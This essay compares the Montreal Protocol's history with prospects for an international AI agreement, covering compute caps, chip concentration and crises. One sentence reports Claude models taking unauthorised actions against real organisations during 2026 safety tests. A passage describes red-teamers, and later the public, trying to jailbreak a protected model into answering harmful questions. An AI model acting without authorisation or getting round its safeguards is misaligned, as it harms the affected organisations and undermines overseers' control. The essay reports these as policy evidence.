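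Other writers are more doubtful. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) attributes Montreal's success to a clear scientific consensus, identifiable alternatives and financial help for developing countries, and warns that AI moves faster and involves more actors and stronger competition. Montreal's three conditions were closer to being met in 1990, when governments set up the fund for developing countries, than in 1987. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses CFCs only as a precedent for the environmental damage that AI's data centres may cause.

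In September 2025 Susan Solomon, who measured the Antarctic ozone hole in the 1980s, discussed AI in "The Crisis That United Humanity", an episode of the podcast *Your Undivided Attention*. She said that American consumers gave up spray cans while Europeans did not, so American producers lost sales to European ones and the US government came under pressure to negotiate. This appears to be the only comparison with AI that mentions the transatlantic split.

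Some of the history in the episode is wrong. Solomon said that 75 per cent of CFCs went into spray cans when the hole appeared, but sprays accounted for about a third of the reporting companies' sales of CFC-11 and CFC-12 in 1983. She also described the original Protocol as a freeze with a hope of later cuts, although it contained a 50 per cent cut that would take effect unless the parties voted to stop it. The producers' page, Center for Humane Technology's *The Crisis That United Humanity* (2025), states that all 198 UN member nations came together in Montreal to sign the agreement, but 55 states attended, and Solomon spoke of some 25 countries joining at first. An agreement that about 25 countries signed, and that required the industrial ones to halve their use, is a different precedent for AI from a universal freeze.

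Scher and Finke treat the Protocol as a finished agreement and do not mention the two camps. Writers on other subjects give more of this history. Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) credits the Toronto Group with the resolution that led to a protocol, though it lists Denmark as a member instead of Switzerland. Jehn, in a June 2026 blog post on climate policy, names the countries that supported and opposed controls. Neither explains that the opponents had a rival proposal.

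### Governments propose what they have already done

In 1985 the Community proposed a package that required no new cuts from its members, and the Toronto Group proposed spray-can controls that most of its members already had. Both cited the same scientific committee. Each side favored controls that required little further change from its own members, and the same may be true of positions on AI. When EU officials recommend binding rules for powerful models, they recommend what the EU has already passed. American officials who prefer voluntary testing are likewise favoring existing federal policy.

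The objection is that a country's past policy is evidence of what it believes. American agencies banned CFC sprays in 1978 because they took the prediction of ozone loss seriously. When the United States asked for a worldwide ban in 1983, both its beliefs and its costs favored a ban, so nobody could tell from the proposal which mattered more.

A government's beliefs are easier to distinguish from the effect of its past costs when it offers to take on new ones. Denmark accepted both Nordic articles in 1983 although it had only the Community's partial limit on sprays. The American plan of November 1986 would have required cuts in American refrigeration, foam and solvents. Offers like these are much better evidence of concern, so it helps to ask what an AI proposal would require of its sponsor. California's incident-reporting law is evidence of this kind because several of the leading developers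 have their headquarters there, but endorsing a summit declaration is not, because the declarations imposed no obligations.

Expected costs probably matter more for AI than past ones, since few governments have spent much on AI rules. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) argues that AI developers can relocate more easily than factories, so a country that regulates alone may lose them. Climate talks raised a similar fear. Under the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, China did not have to cut its emissions because it counted as a developing country. According to Tech Policy Press' *After Paris What Future AI Summits Must Learn from Climate Change*, American politicians objected that limits would handicap their economy while China grew on coal. A government with such fears may oppose a law even if it takes the danger seriously.

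### Shared assessments and shared scenarios

Until 1987, both sides in the ozone dispute could cite the same scientific assessment, because each could combine it with its own assumption about how fast CFC use would grow. The Würzburg meeting, where modellers ran identical cases through rival models, made it harder for both sides to do this. This suggests that governments divided over AI would gain more from running the same scenarios than from commissioning another joint report.

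The timing is a problem for this inference, since the Community's ministers had accepted a cut three weeks before the meeting. Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, also doubts that unified assessments explain the treaty at all. He gives much of the credit to the American spray-can ban, consumers and practical substitutes. He notes that the Ozone Trends Panel's report, perhaps the most important on long-term ozone loss, came out only in 1988.

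The Würzburg meeting may help explain why the cut rose from 20 to 50 per cent between April and July 1987, but it cannot explain why the Community accepted a cut at all. Mostafa Tolba's drafting also pushed towards a larger cut, so the meeting's own effect on the size is uncertain. The meeting clearly moved the argument from the models to the forecasts of demand.

In an AI equivalent, institutes from several governments would run the same tests on the same models under the same conditions, then explain any differences. Britain's AI Security Institute and Anthropic came close to this when they examined the same test incident. They agreed that newer models behaved better but disagreed about why, which narrowed the question. Finke suggests a smaller step, a survey of American and Chinese experts on what the risks are and which remedies look promising, but expects many contradictory answers at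 first.

The modellers at Würzburg all calculated what percentage of ozone would be lost from a given tonnage of CFCs. No accepted model converts an amount of AI development into an amount of harm, so institutes would have trouble comparing forecasts of damage, though they could compare what today's systems can do.

### Producers' interests and their governments' positions

After the 1978 ban, American CFC producers complained that European firms had gained an unfair advantage in world markets. Grundmann thinks this may explain why, from 1986, the Americans reconsidered their opposition to controls while the Europeans kept citing scientific uncertainty. Adil Najam of Boston University told GESDA that the market leaders also faced growing competition from Mexico, India, China and South Africa, and expected regulation to hurt those rivals more. Climate policy offers a parallel. China helped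 bring down the Copenhagen summit of 2009, according to *Notes from the other existential risk*, but it now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels and is filling the gap the United States left in climate cooperation.

Some governments, however, moved before their producers did, and their policies changed the producers' interests. West Germany called for severe restrictions twenty months before Hoechst accepted a phase-out, and the American plan of November 1986 went much further than DuPont had offered. According to the Stimson Center, industry's opposition faded once companies saw that controls were inevitable.

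The 1978 ban gave American producers a reason to want the same rules everywhere, and their support then made it easier for Washington to ask for a treaty. Something similar could happen with AI if one country regulated first. According to Finke, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in early 2026 that they would favour slower development but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. American CFC producers took a similar position in 1986, accepting limits if their competitors faced them too.

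Solomon doubts that AI companies will behave as the chemical firms did. CFCs did not make those firms much money, she said, while AI companies are thinking about enormous sums. Jehn points out that CFCs were one product among many for their makers, whereas an oil company without oil has almost nothing left. A company like Anthropic, which sells little besides its models, is closer to the oil company, while Google, which has other large businesses, is closer to DuPont.

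### A common unit and a few producers

In 1987 the Community wanted to limit production and the Americans wanted to limit consumption. Negotiators could combine the two limits because both were measured in tonnes. There were also few producers to regulate. Grundmann quotes Falkner's finding that five firms in four countries dominated world output.

CFCs were already counted in tonnes and made by the same firms in 1985, when the talks failed, so these facts cannot have made governments want to agree. They made a compromise easy to write once governments wanted one, because a delegation could move from a 20 per cent cut to a 50 per cent cut without reopening the question of what to count.

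Supporters of AI limits point out that computer chip production is similarly concentrated. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world make the main processing part of advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track everything that leaves them. The blogger alexbaxter1, in *The Architecture of the Threshold*, calls this supply chain today's equivalent of measured CFC production. In a discussion that Dlal started on the Effective Altruism Forum in September 2024, one participant called ozone "an exceptionally easy problem to solve" and a poor guide to AI. Another replied that AI also depends on a handful of laboratories, all in one country. That reply is now out of date, because by one estimate, which Finke cites, Chinese models trail American ones by only about seven months.

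In principle, the Montreal formula could apply to chips, with one limit on the chips a country makes and another on the chips it makes plus imports minus exports. But a company can rent chips abroad over the internet, and the formula would count them in the country where they are located, not the customer's country. The Protocol has a similar but smaller gap, since countries do not count the CFCs inside imported refrigerators.

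Trade rules might transfer better to AI, because advanced chips, like CFCs, are a narrow class of goods. The Protocol barred imports of CFCs from countries that stayed outside it. Jehn says this would be hard to copy for climate because making almost any traded product emits fossil carbon.

### What CFCs had that AI lacks

CFCs were worth far less than AI is. Scher compares a CFC market of about $10 billion with Nvidia's stock market value of $4 trillion in 2025, but this sets a year's sales against the value of a whole company. The $10 billion also looks high for the chemicals alone, since the Community's producers sold only about $218 million worth in 1977. A closer comparison is annual investment. In *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper for the London think tank Chatham House, Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026) report private AI investment of $110 billion in the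 United States alone, eleven times Scher's figure for CFCs.

CFCs also had substitutes, although the record of 1986 does not show that all of them were ready. *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* likewise disputes the claim that ozone was an easy problem because alternatives already existed. But chemists knew they needed a gas that would cool a refrigerator without carrying chlorine to the stratosphere. With AI, as Scher points out, the abilities that make a system useful also make it dangerous. The closest thing to a substitute is research on AI that developers could mathematically prove safe, and Finke notes that many people in the field treat this as intractable.

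The harm from CFCs had one physical mechanism and one main measure, the ozone column. The harms that people fear from AI range from engineered pandemics to unemployment and loss of human control, each with its own causes. Grundmann distinguishes "tame" problems, which have a recognisable solution, from "wicked" ones, where people dispute what success would be. He calls ozone tame because governments could aim to return chlorine to its earlier level, and by this standard AI is wicked. But ozone looked less tame at the time, when scientists' estimates of the eventual loss kept changing.

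No government expected CFCs to bring military advantage, but Wilkinson and colleagues write that the United States and China both see AI as a way to gain or keep global dominance. They add that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to its companies' confidential models. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) acknowledges that national security is a leading argument against limits. The podcast's hosts found some encouragement in the 2016 agreement on HFCs, which the United States and China both supported. But Solomon says that industry wanted that deal, which makes it less encouraging for AI.

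The United States accounted for about a third of world CFC production and use, according to the Stimson Center, and in 1987 it was pressing for controls. It also leads in AI but rejects global governance of it. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that China might move first by banning uncontrollable systems at home, which would reassure other countries that they could follow. The Nordic countries moved early on ozone, but their example did not persuade Britain or France, which gave way only after the United States, the largest producer, had backed controls and its Congress was considering trade restrictions.

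### What could take the place of tonnes

Most proposals are based on computing power. Finke assumes a ceiling on the arithmetic operations used to train a model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Scher and three colleagues, similarly sets thresholds for training, along with a system for tracking chips. It would require owners to register any cluster as powerful as eight of Nvidia's H100 chips. A cluster of that size costs $200,000 to $300,000. One H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a data centre with 50,000 of them is hard to hide, but smaller sites are much harder to find.

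A market could then share out the permitted total. The World Economic Forum's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* (2026) describes tradable permits for large-scale computing, which inspectors would enforce through random audits and rising penalties. The permits would go to the highest-value uses. Trading works for carbon dioxide because a tonne does the same damage whoever emits it, but with AI the most valuable use of computing power could also be the most dangerous.

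Computing power is also a poor match for tonnes because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same number of operations, whereas a tonne of CFC-12 released in 2000 carried as much chlorine as one released in 1980. If new methods halved the computing power needed for a given ability each year, then after Finke's five years a fixed ceiling would allow a model that would have needed 32 times as much computing power at the start. Scher's treaty would therefore ban some AI research as well, and he calls verifying that ban one of the plan's weak points.

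Governments could instead limit what systems can do. Finke thinks this would capture the danger more accurately but sees no reliable way to specify those abilities. In one experiment he describes, testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model answer ten harmful questions, and none got all ten answered. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. The result depended on who was trying, which was not a problem with the Dobson spectrophotometer that scientists used to measure ozone over Halley.

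*The Closing Window* (2026) adds that nobody knows before training what an AI system will be able to do. It also describes how governments could lose the option of restraint, because chips are spreading to smaller countries, companies publish methods for training models on scattered machines, and nobody could verify that a dangerous model had been deleted. James Hammitt's 1986 comparison of early and late CFC controls assumed that governments could wait and still make deeper cuts later. If *The Closing Window* is right, that assumption fails for AI, and the case for waiting is weaker than it was for ozone.

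### Whether AI has had its ozone hole

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on AI rules may have to wait for a crisis, such as a financial collapse or the loss of control over a system, because governments will not accept the burdens of cooperation before then. They cite the Chernobyl accident, which led to international rules on nuclear safety, and the financial crisis of 2007–08, which led to new rules for banks. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* contrasts the lack of consensus on AI with the unified response to Hiroshima. Solomon says that people act on problems that are personal, perceptible and practical to solve, and she thinks AI is still too new for most people to judge.

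Others can point to harm that has already happened. The UN's scientific panel found documented links between flattering chatbots and severe mental health problems. One of the podcast's hosts suggested that AI companions could bring a remote danger into ordinary lives, as the discovery of ozone loss in the north did. In 2026 Claude models also took unauthorised actions against real organisations during safety tests.

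Experts dispute the causes of AI incidents, as they once disputed the cause of the ozone hole. But the record of AI incidents is weaker, because the British had decades of comparable ozone readings from Halley. Finke cites a database that counted 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them the work of malicious actors, but such a count can rise because people use AI more or report more incidents.

The discovery of the ozone hole was also less decisive than people hoping for an AI equivalent tend to assume. The Community did not make its first concession until 19 months after British scientists published their findings. The negotiators already had a treaty framework and a mandate for further talks, which they had adopted two months before the discovery became public. This fits another finding of Wilkinson and colleagues, that responses to a crisis work best when institutions, expertise and monitoring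 already exist.

### A case chosen because it succeeded

People cite the Montreal Protocol because it worked, but the features they find in it may also be common to failures, so it is useful to compare it with one. Governments approached climate change in much the same way, with a framework convention in 1992 and the Kyoto Protocol in 1997, which required rich countries to cut emissions by an average of 5 per cent. At Copenhagen in 2009, five countries drafted an accord, and others rejected it because they had not helped draft it, according to GESDA. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target. By September 2025, only 57 of its 194 parties had submitted the plans due that February, as Finke notes. The United States has left the agreement twice, most recently after giving notice in January 2025, as Zaelke records.

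| | CFCs, 1987 | Climate | AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Tonnes, weighted by damage to ozone | Tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent | None agreed, computing power proposed |
| Producers | Five dominant firms in four countries | Most industries in every country | A few developers and chip factories |
| Joint scientific assessment | Yes | Yes, since 1990 | Yes, since 2025 |
| Main producers' attitude to limits | American firms in favour, Europeans reluctant | Fossil fuel firms opposed | Some leaders in favour if rivals comply |
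| Military value | None | Indirect | High |

Climate negotiators had a common unit of measurement and a joint assessment and still failed to secure deep cuts, so neither is enough. Grundmann observes that dissent has persisted despite the assessments of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which suggests that a shared report does not end a dispute. Ozone and climate differ much more clearly in how concentrated the producers are. AI is closer to ozone in this respect but closer to climate in economic value. Resources' *Four Lessons from Energy and Climate Policy for Governing Artificial Intelligence* favors the climate comparison but warns that some experts expect catastrophic AI risks within several years rather than decades.

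Jehn summarises another explanation for the climate failure, from the economist Scott Barrett. If countries knew exactly how much they could emit before disaster, each would have a strong reason to stay within its share as long as the others did. When the limit is uncertain, each is tempted to assume the most generous figure. Ozone negotiators at least had an estimate that a cut of about 85 per cent would stop CFCs from building up, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

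Hindsight can also distort the comparison. *Anarchist Automation* (2026) codes six past cases of industrial harm and lists CFCs as having a substitute at less than twice the price, while PFAS (long-lasting industrial chemicals) and methane from livestock had none. But at the Rome workshop in 1986, producers on both sides of the Atlantic expected substitutes to cost at least three times as much as CFCs. Anyone coding the case that year would have grouped CFCs with PFAS and livestock methane.

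The Protocol has also had failures. American farmers delayed the end of methyl bromide, a pesticide that destroys ozone, by winning an exemption for cases where a ban would cause "significant market disruption". Jehn considers that phrase far too broad. In 2018, eight years after the worldwide ban on CFC-11, scientists reported unexpected emissions of it, which investigators traced to illegal production in China. The producers were breaking a rule that governments could express in tonnes and check by measuring the atmosphere.
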